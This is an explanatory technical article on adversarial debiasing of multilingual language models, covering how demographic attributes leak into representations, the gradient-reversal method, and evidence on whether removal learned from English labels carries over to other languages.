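# Adversarial debiasing of multilingual models: whether removing demographic information carries over to other languages

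## Demographic information in multilingual models, and the argument for transfer

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its decisions about a text do not depend on a protected attribute, meaning a demographic trait, such as gender, age or race, that should be irrelevant to the decision. During training, a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the attribute from the model's internal representation of each text, and the training procedure adjusts the model until those predictions fail. The method needs texts labelled with the attribute, and most such texts are in English. Many language models, however, process a hundred languages with one set of parameters. The question of transfer is whether using English texts to remove gender information from such a model also removes it from the model's representations of Polish or Hindi texts.

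### How a representation comes to hold an author's gender

In a neural text classifier, an encoder turns the text into a representation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a smaller classifier makes its prediction from that representation alone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write this as f(x) = c(h(x)), where x is the text, h the encoder and c the classifier. If h(x) contains no information about a demographic attribute, the prediction f(x) cannot depend on that attribute.

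Leaving gender out of the input does not achieve this, because the wording reveals it. Computational linguists have predicted authors' age, gender and other traits from text for over twenty years. Elazar and Goldberg tested whether representations trained for other tasks also contain this information. They trained small networks on tweets for two tasks, predicting whether a deleted emoji was positive or negative and predicting whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that knowing the demographic group did not help with either task. Then they trained an attacker, a new classifier that predicts the attribute from the finished representations alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker's accuracy for race was 64.5% on the emoji task and 71.5% on the mention task, where it also reached 60.1% for gender and 59.4% for age. (The race labels came from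 a statistical estimate based partly on the words of the tweets, which made race unusually easy to predict.) When the researchers skewed the data so that race correlated with the emoji label, as demographic traits often do with real labels, accuracy for race on that task rose to 73.5%.

The likely reason is that spelling, slang and emoji help to predict sentiment, people of different ages and backgrounds use them differently, and ordinary training does not remove the extra demographic information. DeepMoji, a much larger encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets only to predict emoji, let the attacker predict race with 84.7% accuracy, and gender and age with about 67%.

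### One space for many languages

Much of the research on transfer uses multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google released in 2018. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages, using a single shared vocabulary of word fragments. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that the model receives no marker of which language it is processing, and that nothing in its training explicitly pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar representations. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. It uses the same training method on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, again without translations.

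Both models nevertheless allow zero-shot transfer. A developer can train them on a task in one or more source languages, then apply them in a target language for which they had no training data on that task. Pires and colleagues trained mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, and it then labelled Hindi, which uses Devanagari, with 91% accuracy. When trained on English, the model reached 87% on Bulgarian but only 49% on Japanese, and the researchers suspected that differences in word order caused the gap.

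They also took 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences that translate each other, computed a vector for each sentence, and averaged the differences from each English vector to its German partner. They then added this average to each English sentence's vector and looked for the nearest German sentence. In all but the lowest layers of the model, that sentence was the correct translation more than half the time. So the two languages occupy different regions of the space, but meanings are arranged similarly within each region. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) places this alignment in mBERT's lower layers and finds that the upper layers mostly perform the task.

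Newer models show the same mixture. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) studied EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European languages, by transplanting its internal vectors. In the paper's example, the researchers record the vectors for "mill" while the model translates it from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, average them, and insert the average while the model translates "skirt" from Estonian to French. If the model outputs the French word for "mill", the vectors must encode the concept in a form that isn't specific to one language. For most language pairs, the transplant worked about as well as plain translation or better, from early in training, though languages with little training data fitted the shared space less well. *Double Trouble* (2026) found a subtler limit on sharing by comparing models trained on English alone with models trained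 on English and one other language. The second language shifts where English concepts lie relative to one another.

### Why debiasing has to cross languages

Common debiasing methods require each text to be labeled with its associated social group, and Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, call that annotation costly. To produce the gender and age labels used in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, for example, annotators looked up 436 Twitter users one by one, consulting their LinkedIn profiles, names and photographs.

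Much less data with demographic labels is available outside English. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) used a multilingual collection of tweets for detecting hate speech in its debiasing work. The collection has 31,691 English training tweets with a gender label, 6,806 Polish ones, 1,900 Spanish, 1,605 Italian and 816 Portuguese. Only 134 of the Portuguese tweets belong to the smaller gender group. Even so, these languages are comparatively well served. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers on bias beyond English and found no test for Hausa or Javanese, each of which has tens of millions of speakers. Most of the papers only measured bias, and few tried to reduce it.

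Researchers usually make up for a shortage of data in one language by translating data from another. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 recent multilingual benchmarks and found that translations make up 56% of the language versions of their datasets. Translation is a poor substitute for original data on demographic attributes. An English tweet machine-translated into Hindi keeps its author's label, but it does not show how a Hindi-speaking woman of fifty writes. Transfer is appealing because, if removal learned from English labels also worked in Hindi, researchers would need Hindi labels only to check the result. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, give this as a practical reason for studying whether removal transfers between languages.

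### The Multilingual BiasBios data

Several experiments on transfer use the same collection of short biographies, which began in English. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines of the form "[name] is a [occupation]" and kept the text that followed. The task is to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography. In their made-up example, "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" supplies the label, and the classifier must predict "nurse" from sentences about her degree and her experience in patient support and diabetes. The gender label comes from pronouns such as "she" and "he", so it is binary and describes the subject of the biography, who may not be its author.

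In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of search in Spanish, French and German. The biographies describe different people from the English ones and were written for readers of each language rather than translated from English.

| Language | Biographies | Occupations | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 397,907 | 28 | 1.2 |
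| Spanish | 82,863 | 72 | 2.7 |
| French | 59,490 | 27 | 2.5 |
| German | 12,976 | 27 | 3.5 |

The totals make the smaller languages look better covered than they are. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) keeps only occupations with at least 1,000 men and 1,000 women, which leaves 16 in English, six in Spanish and four in French. The studies also don't all use the same texts. Gonen and colleagues could not download the collection, so they gathered it again with the original scripts and dropped German because they recovered too little of it. Shao and colleagues report results for English, German and French, but they list sizes for English, Spanish and French.

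Researchers often "scrub" the biographies first, deleting names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". This removes the plainest signs of gender in English, but in Spanish or French the endings of many nouns, adjectives and participles still show it. A scrubbed Spanish biography can therefore reveal gender far more explicitly than a scrubbed English one.

### Three measures that can disagree

Studies of debiasing measure success in three ways. One is leakage, which is how far an attacker's accuracy exceeds chance when predicting the protected attribute from the representation. If guessing gives 50% accuracy and the attacker reaches 64.5%, leakage is 14.5 points.

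A performance gap is the difference between demographic groups in a classifier's accuracy or error rates. With the biographies, the usual version is the true-positive-rate gap. For gender g and occupation y, De-Arteaga and colleagues define it as

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(~g, y)

where Y is the person's real occupation, Ŷ the predicted one, G the person's gender and ~g the other gender. In words: of the women who really are surgeons, what share does the classifier recognise as surgeons, and how does that compare with the share for men? Such gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose that 15% of surgeons are women, and that the classifier recognises half of the women and 70% of the men. Women then make up only about 11% of the surgeons it finds. To get one figure for all occupations, Zhao and colleagues average the sizes of the gaps and ignore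 their signs, since otherwise a gap in favour of women among nurses would cancel one in favour of men among surgeons.

The stereotype score uses no classifier of people and measures how often a language model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a matched alternative, such as one that differs only in the group it mentions. A model with no preference would score 50%. The best-known sets of such sentences are CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023) repeats a criticism of both, that some of their pairs do not express a real stereotype or do not make logical sense.

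An invented example shows how the three can diverge. A recruitment firm uses a multilingual model to sort 4,000 Portuguese biographies, half of them about women, into 20 occupations. The biographies include those of 100 female and 100 male nurses. The firm debiases the model and repeats its measurements.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's accuracy on gender, all biographies | 80% | 55% |
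| Female nurses recognised, out of 100 | 90 | 88 |
| Male nurses recognised, out of 100 | 70 | 68 |
| Stereotyped sentence preferred, out of 100 pairs | 60 | 66 |

Leakage has fallen from 30 points to five, the gap for nurses is still 20 points, and the stereotype score has gone up. These results are compatible. The attacker's accuracy is an average over 4,000 people, of whom one in twenty is a nurse, so much of the gender information about nurses can remain with little effect on the average. The stereotype score depends on the words the language model predicts in test sentences, and neither the attacker nor the occupation classifier uses those predictions. Real measurements also diverge. Ramesh and colleagues cite three studies that found no reliable correlation between bias measured inside a model and bias in the tasks people use it for.

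### The argument in four claims

The hope that adversarial debiasing will carry over to other languages rests on a chain of four claims that papers seldom write out in full.

1. Adversarial training removes the attribute from the model's representations in the language that supplied the labels.
2. The model encodes the attribute in the same way in other languages.
3. Removal learned in one language therefore works in the others.
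4. Decisions about people in those other languages then become fairer.

Suppose that English biographies of women and of men differ, on average, along one direction in the representation space, and that adversarial training on English changes the encoder so that this difference disappears. The encoder processes German with the same parameters, so if German biographies differed along the same direction, the change should remove the difference there too. Shao and colleagues formalize this assumption for a related method by assuming that the average representation in any language is a weighted mixture of a few prototypes that all languages share.

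The evidence for shared spaces is not enough to support Claim 2. Translation tests and transplanted concepts show that a model represents a sentence about a mill similarly in two languages. Claim 2 is about how the model encodes traces of a person's gender or age, which may lie in grammar in one language and in topic or slang in another. It also has to hold for all of those traces, because an attacker in the target language needs only one that the adversary never encountered.

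The last step changes the measure, because the claims about removal concern leakage, while fairer decisions would show up as smaller performance gaps. Elazar and Goldberg prove that, in data balanced for both the task and the attribute, a classifier whose representation leaks nothing has no true-positive-rate gap. The proof covers only complete removal. As the example of the invented nurses shows, a large but partial fall in leakage can leave a gap unchanged, so the claim about fairness needs its own measurements in the target language.

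## How adversarial debiasing works

In adversarial debiasing, developers train an encoder together with two small classifiers, which take as input h, the encoder's representation of a text x. The task classifier predicts the task label, such as an occupation, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute. After training, developers discard the adversary and keep the encoder and the task classifier.

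### The min-max objective

Each classifier has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. If a woman wrote a text and the adversary gives "female" a probability of 80%, its loss on that text is 0.22. At 50%, a guess, the loss is 0.69.

Write T for the task classifier's loss and A for the adversary's. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, combine the two in one objective:

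min over encoder and task classifier, max over adversary: T − λA

The developers choose the weight λ (lambda), which is a positive number. Because A has a minus sign, the adversary maximises the expression by lowering its own loss, which means predicting gender well. The encoder is trained to minimise the expression by lowering the task loss and raising the adversary's loss. The task classifier affects only T. The solution is a saddle point, where neither side can improve its result by changing only its own parameters.

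Adversarial debiasing works only if the adversary keeps learning. Against a fixed adversary, the encoder could swap the features that indicate male and female authorship. The adversary might then give the right answer a probability of only 20%, which would raise its loss to 1.61, but anyone could still recover gender by reversing its predictions. Elazar and Goldberg therefore treat an attacker's accuracy below 50% as just as informative as accuracy above it. An adversary that keeps training soon corrects for the swap. In theory, the encoder can then keep defeating it only by producing a representation from which even the best possible adversary can do no better than guess, but Elazar and Goldberg found that in practice a new attacker could recover some information about the attribute even after the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance.

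### Gradient reversal and the three updates

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each parameter, the software computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient computation starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers.

Adversarial training must update the adversary to lower A and the encoder to raise it. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, achieved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the two. The layer passes h on unchanged when the network makes predictions, but multiplies gradients by −λ as they travel back. The adversary's parameters come after the layer, so they receive the normal gradient, while the encoder's parameters receive the reversed one. The layer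 has no trainable parameters, so standard software can train the whole network in a single pass.

Dayanik and Padó (2021), in *Disentangling Document Topic and Author Gender in Multiple Languages*, write out the resulting updates separately. With c, a and e for the parameters of the task classifier, adversary and encoder, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of a step, they are:

c ← c − η · ∂T/∂c

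a ← a − η · ∂A/∂a

e ← e − η · (∂T/∂e − λ · ∂A/∂e)

Only the encoder's update contains λ. If the minus sign before λ were a plus, the encoder would learn features that help both classifiers, and training would make gender easier to predict from its output.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer treatment of the same method, multiplies the gradient by −1 in the reversal layer and places λ on the adversary's loss instead. The encoder takes the same step either way, but in the longer version λ also scales the adversary's steps, so a small λ slows the adversary's learning too.

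### One update in numbers

Suppose, as an invented example, that an encoder has just two parameters, both currently 1.00, and that the learning rate is 0.1. On one batch of biographies, the gradients of the task loss are −0.8 for the first parameter and −0.2 for the second. The gradients of the adversary's loss are −0.2 and −0.6. A negative gradient means that raising the parameter lowers the loss, so raising the first parameter mostly helps to predict occupation and slightly helps to predict gender, while raising the second does the reverse.

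With λ = 1, the combined gradient for the second parameter is −0.2 − (1 × −0.6) = 0.4. The parameter moves by −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04, to 0.96. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The last two columns show estimates of how the step changes each loss, calculated by multiplying each gradient by its parameter's movement and adding the results.

| λ | First parameter | Second parameter | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
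|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 1.02 | −0.068 | −0.028 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.99 | −0.054 | −0.008 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.96 | −0.040 | +0.012 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.72 | +0.072 | +0.172 |

Without the reversed gradient (λ = 0), learning the task also makes gender easier to predict. At λ = 0.5, the reversed gradient reduces this effect but doesn't cancel it. At λ = 1, the encoder gets better at the task while gender gets harder to predict. At λ = 5, the step hides gender much faster but makes the task classifier worse. The adversary takes the same ordinary step whatever the value of λ, so a parameter of 0.70 with a gradient of 0.3 moves to 0.67.

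The break-even point in this example is λ = 0.7, but it depends on the gradients, which change with every batch, model and task. That helps to explain why published values differ so widely. Li and colleagues used 0.001. Elazar and Goldberg used 1 by default and tried values from 0.5 to 5; at 5, their network for the emoji task never got above chance. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ during training, because an adversary that has barely begun to learn sends the encoder mostly noise. If p is the fraction of training completed, their schedule is

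λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

which gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

### From image domains to demographic attributes

Ganin and Lempitsky worked on domain adaptation, not on removing demographic information. In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled data of one kind and is then applied to data of another kind. In one experiment, the source images were handwritten digits on a plain background, and the target images were similar digits blended into colour photographs. The adversary predicted which set an image came from. A network trained only on the source images recognised 57% of the target digits. Adding the adversary raised this to 81%, while a network trained with target labels reached 99%. The method failed in a harder case, going from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

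Half of each training batch consisted of source images with digit labels, and the other half of target images without them. The task loss covered only the source half, but the adversary's loss covered both, because the adversary's label was the collection an image came from, which was known for every image.

Li and colleagues replaced the image's domain with the author's gender, age and location. They gave each attribute its own adversary and its own λ, and subtracted all the weighted losses from the task loss. One experiment predicted the star ratings of reviews on the website Trustpilot. The location adversary's accuracy fell from 53.4% to 22.1%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five locations, and the rating classifier did as well as before. The 22.1% comes from the kind of classifier used in training rather than from a fresh attacker, so it may understate the leakage. In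 a second experiment, on labelling parts of speech, the accuracy gap between authors over 45 and those under 35 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3. The researchers discarded every review that was not in English, since a review's language would have revealed its author's location.

### An adversary that reads the output

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, connected the adversary to the model's output instead of its representation. Their main test used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute.

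An adversary that receives only the prediction pushes the model towards demographic parity, where it predicts a high income equally often for men and women. That can conflict with accuracy. In the test data, 30% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners, so even perfect predictions would contain some information about sex.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the adversary the person's true income. The adversary can learn from true income alone that high earners are more often men, so the model's prediction adds information about sex only if the model's errors differ by sex among people with the same true income. Removing that extra information leads to equality of odds, also called equalized odds, which means that the distribution of predictions at each true income level is the same for both sexes. With a yes-or-no outcome, both sexes then have the same true-positive rate and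 the same false-positive rate.

| Error rate in the census test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High earners missed, women | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| High earners missed, men | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Others wrongly predicted to be high earners, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Others wrongly predicted to be high earners, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Both gaps nearly closed, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. However, the first gap narrowed because the model missed more high-earning men. It found almost no additional high-earning women.

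Zhang and colleagues also use a different update rule. Before adding the reversed gradient, they subtract the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that learning the task cannot help the adversary. In the two-parameter example, this subtraction alone gives the same step as λ = 0.7, the break-even value. Their weight α, which plays the role of λ, then sets how much further the step goes.

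They prove that the model satisfies the chosen definition of fairness if training converges and the best possible adversary gains no advantage from seeing the prediction. Their convergence argument relies on mathematical conditions that, they acknowledge, neural networks rarely meet. In the census test, early versions often ended nearer to demographic parity than to equality of odds, until the researchers increased α steadily during training. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

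The adversary's input determines what the training targets. An adversary applied to the model's output targets performance gaps. It can leave gender fully readable in the representation h because it has no access to h, so a different classifier later trained on the same encoder may not be protected. An adversary applied to h targets leakage, and no later classifier can use the information it removes. This makes it the more natural choice for a multilingual encoder that many developers will reuse.

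### Stronger adversaries and other places to train them

A single adversary may rely on a few obvious cues and miss the rest. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries and groups of adversaries with different random starting parameters. The encoder received the reversed gradients of the whole group, which puts more pressure on it and makes training unstable, much as a larger λ does. With five adversaries, the task classifier stayed at chance for five passes through the data before it began to improve, and with ten it did not learn at all.

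Adversaries with different starting points can still learn the same cues. To make each learn different ones, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added constraints that push the adversaries' hidden representations to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). They report less bias and more stable training than with standard adversarial methods.

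Another 2021 paper by the same three researchers trains the adversary on separate data. This is possible because the loss of an adversary that reads only h doesn't depend on the task label. Texts labelled with gender and texts labelled with occupation can therefore come from different collections. In a multilingual setting, they could even be in different languages, such as English texts with gender labels and Polish texts with occupation labels.

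Developers can also debias a model before they choose a task. In *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning* (2023), Ernst, Marton and colleagues continued training the language model BERT on its original task of filling in missing words. The training text was first sentences from English biographies, and an adversary predicted the gender of the person described. They kept 10 of the model's 13 layers fixed and changed only the upper ones. Debiasing took about 18 hours on modest hardware. The debiased model can be used for many tasks, although it lost some accuracy at predicting occupations.

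### Uses in 2026

Most work on adversarial debiasing of text dates from 2018 to 2022, but researchers still use the method. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, applied gradient reversal to RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, in a hate speech detector. The protected attribute is the group a post is about, such as women or refugees, not its author's group. Another component learns to mark the words that human annotators gave as reasons for their judgement.

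The researchers wanted the model's explanations to be equally good for every group. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the words that most influenced the model matched those chosen by annotators, then took the difference between the highest and lowest group scores. Raising λ steadily reduced this gap. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose slightly up to λ = 0.5 and then dropped.

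| λ | Gap in explanation quality | F1 score, averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 73.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 73.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.024 | 73.3% |

The adversary was responsible for most of the improvement. Adding it alone to an ordinary RoBERTa classifier cut the gap from 0.058 to 0.036, while training on the annotators' words alone cut it only to 0.052. These figures concern explanations, so they don't show how much demographic information an attacker could still recover from the representation.

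In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) applied a closely related method to a much larger model, with about seven billion parameters, that writes reports on chest X-rays. Retraining all the parameters would take a lot of computation, so they trained only small added modules called adapters and the component that feeds image information into the language model. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a classifier learns to predict the patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal representation. In the second, the researchers hold the classifier fixed and update the adapters and image component to reduce an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much the representation reveals about the attribute. The estimate compares the probability the classifier assigns to a patient's true attribute when given that patient's representation with the probability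 it assigns when given another patient's. If the two are equal on average, the estimate is zero.

Bhosale and colleagues also built a more conventional baseline with an adversarial classifier trained in advance. It scored 6.8, compared with 19.4 for FairLLaVA, on a measure that rewards clinically correct reports and penalises differences between men and women. They attribute the poor result to the model losing clinical knowledge during debiasing. This is one implementation on one type of model, but it suggests that the older method may not scale up without changes. They did not test other languages, although one of their collections contains Spanish reports, which they used in English translation.

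### Designs for a multilingual model

In a multilingual model, developers must also decide which languages the adversary's loss covers.

| Design | Gender labels required | Texts in the adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|
| One adversary, one source language | Source language only | Source language only |
| One adversary, pooled languages | Every pooled language | All pooled languages |
| One adversary per language, shared encoder | Every language covered | Each adversary's own language |
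| Separate model per language | Every language covered | Each model's own language |

Pooling the languages is simple, but the largest one dominates. In the hate-speech tweets that Shao and colleagues used, 74% of the gender-labelled texts across the five languages are English and 2% are Portuguese. If every text counts equally, the encoder can do well overall while removing little gender information from the Portuguese texts. Developers can correct this by giving Portuguese texts more weight, but the adversary may then overfit to a few hundred tweets.

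Pooling can also create a correlation between gender and language. In the Multilingual BiasBios data, about 55% of the English biographies and 78% of the German ones describe men. An adversary can therefore predict gender better by detecting German, and the reversed gradient will push the encoder to remove information about language as well. Balancing men and women within each language avoids the problem.

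Using a separate adversary for each language also avoids this problem, because each is trained on only one language. The objective is then the one Li and colleagues used for several attributes, with languages in place of attributes and a separate λ for each language. The adversaries can also learn cues specific to their language, such as the French endings that agree with the speaker's gender. However, this approach needs labels in every language, which transfer is supposed to avoid.

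Dayanik and Padó worked with German, Spanish, French and Turkish transcripts of talks and describe a separate classifier for each language. This design can show whether adversarial training works in each language, but not whether debiasing in one language carries over to another, because the encoders trained for French and Turkish, for example, share no debiasing step.

### What a source-only adversary leaves unconstrained

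Only the design with a single source language would give developers debiasing in languages without labels. The following argument about it comes from the form of the loss and is not an experimental finding. Suppose that all the gender labels are English. The objective is then

T − λ · (average of A(x) over English texts x)

The second term includes no representations of Polish texts. Suppose two encoders produce identical representations of every English text, with gender removed, but only the first also removes gender from Polish texts. Their adversarial terms are equal, so the adversary does not steer training toward the first encoder. The second could realistically arise, because different languages occupy different regions of mBERT's representation space and a network could learn to suppress gender only in the English region.

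Ganin and Lempitsky's adversary did not have this limitation, because its loss included target images. A gender adversary can't use Polish texts in the same way until someone has identified each author's gender. A second adversary that removes language identity could use Polish texts without gender labels, but its loss would not directly measure gender information.

Any effect on Polish must therefore come through parameters that both languages use. When the English adversary changes the encoder, it also changes how the encoder processes Polish. The two-parameter example shows what determines the effect. With λ = 1, the adversary's part of the step moves the parameters by −0.02 and −0.06. Suppose researchers have trained a gender classifier for each of three invented target languages and hold the classifiers fixed. The English step affects the classifiers' losses as follows.

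| Language | Gradients of its gender loss | Change in that loss | Gender becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.2, −0.6 | +0.040 | Harder to read |
| Target A | −0.1, −0.5 | +0.032 | Harder to read |
| Target B | −0.6, +0.2 | 0 | No easier or harder |
| Target C | −0.3, +0.4 | −0.018 | Easier to read |

Removal carries over to language A because gender information there depends on the parameters in nearly the same way as it does in English. In language B the dependence is unrelated to the one in English, and in language C it is partly opposite. Experiments are needed to determine which case applies to a real pair of languages, and the answer could differ between cues within the same language.

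Even the result for language A does not show that gender information was removed. In English, the adversary keeps training and learns to detect gender information that the encoder has moved elsewhere in the representation. No adversary does this for language A, so the English updates might only rearrange the information there, and a newly trained attacker could recover it.

A multilingual model stores a vector for each word fragment in its vocabulary, and the English adversary's gradient reaches only the vectors of fragments that occur in the English texts. The vectors for Hindi fragments in Devanagari script do not change, so removing demographic information in Hindi would depend entirely on the layers above them. If developers keep most of those layers fixed, as Ernst and colleagues did with BERT, even fewer parameters can transfer the removal to Hindi.

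Later training can also undo the debiasing. For example, a company might take an encoder debiased on English and train it further, without an adversary, to sort Polish job applications. If gender helps predict the labels in the company's data, this training pushes the encoder to represent gender again.

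## Whether adversarial training removes the attribute

The argument for transfer starts from the claim that adversarial training removes the attribute in the language that supplied the labels. If that claim is false for English, there is no complete removal to carry over to Polish. Elazar and Goldberg ran the best-known test of the claim, using the English tweets and the two tasks described earlier.

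### What a new attacker recovers

They added an adversary to each tweet classifier. During training, the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50%, which is chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on the same tweets. The attacker had the same design as the adversary, a network with one hidden layer of 300 units.

| Attribute and task | Attacker's accuracy before | After | Share of leakage removed | Task accuracy before and after |
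|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, emoji | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Race, mention | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Gender, mention | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Age, mention | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage in only one of the four cases, and less than a quarter for gender and age. The test was also hard for the attacker, which had to learn from the same representations that the adversary had helped to clean of demographic information. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the first case with 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy for race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

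### How an attacker succeeds where the adversary failed

The adversary's accuracy measures how well one classifier can predict the attribute at one point in training. Suppose a representation has just two numbers and the first one reveals gender. The adversary learns to rely on the first number, and the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to move the information to the second. Until the adversary learns to use the second number, its accuracy is at chance even though that number reveals gender. When it catches up, the encoder can move the information again. An attacker trained afterwards has an easier task, because the representation is fixed and the attacker can train for as long as it needs. Real representations have hundreds of numbers, so the encoder has many more places to move the information.

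This is a plausible mechanism, but Elazar and Goldberg did not establish the cause. They called the gap surprising and checked several explanations. One was that the encoder had overfit, learning to hide race only in the tweets it trained on. If so, an attacker trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the other 10% should have performed at chance, but its accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, depending on the task and attribute.

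They also looked for the part of the encoder responsible for the leakage. The encoder consisted of a vector for each word and a recurrent network, which combines the vectors in order. The researchers swapped these parts between an encoder that leaked a lot and one that leaked less. The attacker reached 59.3% with the leakier word vectors and the less leaky network, and 67.8% with the leakier network and the less leaky vectors. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the encoder combined words.

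Rare words also contributed. The researchers trained ten attackers and picked out the tweets for which at least nine identified race correctly. Some of these tweets contained unusual spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". Words in tweets on which the attackers agreed were rarer in the training data than words in tweets on which they split evenly. A rare word's vector receives few updates, so the adversary has few opportunities to change it.

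### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, larger values of λ and groups of up to five adversaries. For race on the emoji task, only the group of five did better than the standard adversary, lowering the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%. Five adversaries also worked best for gender, lowering the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 54.1%. For age, the attacker's accuracy was lowest, at 53.2%, with λ = 5, but accuracy on the mention task dropped to 69.0%.

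Using a larger adversary or several adversaries had erratic effects. With a 5,000-unit adversary, the attacker predicted age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly better than with no adversary. The attacker predicted race more accurately with two adversaries than with one. Combining the approaches, for instance by using several large adversaries, did not help further. When race correlated with the emoji label, the standard adversary cut the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, and five adversaries cut it to 58.6%.

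These networks were small by today's standards, but later work with larger ones has found similar problems. Orgad and Belinkov tried adversarial training in 2022 and abandoned it as "highly unstable and impractical". Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared methods on race-labelled tweets from the same source and on the English biographies, using BERT fine-tuned on each task. They trained several kinds of nonlinear classifier to predict the attribute from each representation and used the accuracy of the best one. The earlier methods they tested included an adversarial one from 2021, Adversarial Scrubbing. Even the best of these earlier methods left the attribute 12 to 14 points more predictable than chance.

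### Whether the leakage is specific to one collection

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the attackers had found. An attacker picks up any correlation that helps, including ones that hold only in its own data. In their example, the word "bling" might be associated with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films.

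They repeated the experiments on gender and age with the mention task, then applied the trained attackers to texts from other sources. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Texts used for the test | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Twitter collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| 100 other Twitter authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
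| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside the original collection, nearly all the results are close to chance. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 volunteers some of the tweets whose gender labels the attackers were most confident about, and they could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written them. The researchers conclude that the leakage consisted of accidental correlations in one sample, which would not bias decisions about new texts.

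That conclusion is too strong for the first row of the table, where the attackers did better than chance on unseen authors. The other rows do not show that adversarial training works either, since attackers on the untreated encoder also failed there. Barrett and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether adversarial training is a good method.

They did not test race, which leaked most, so their experiments do not contradict the 59.7% result for race on unseen tweets. That result shows that the attacker had not merely memorised its training tweets. However, the unseen tweets came from the same corpus, whose race labels depend partly on wording, so it is still unclear how well a race attacker would do on texts from elsewhere.

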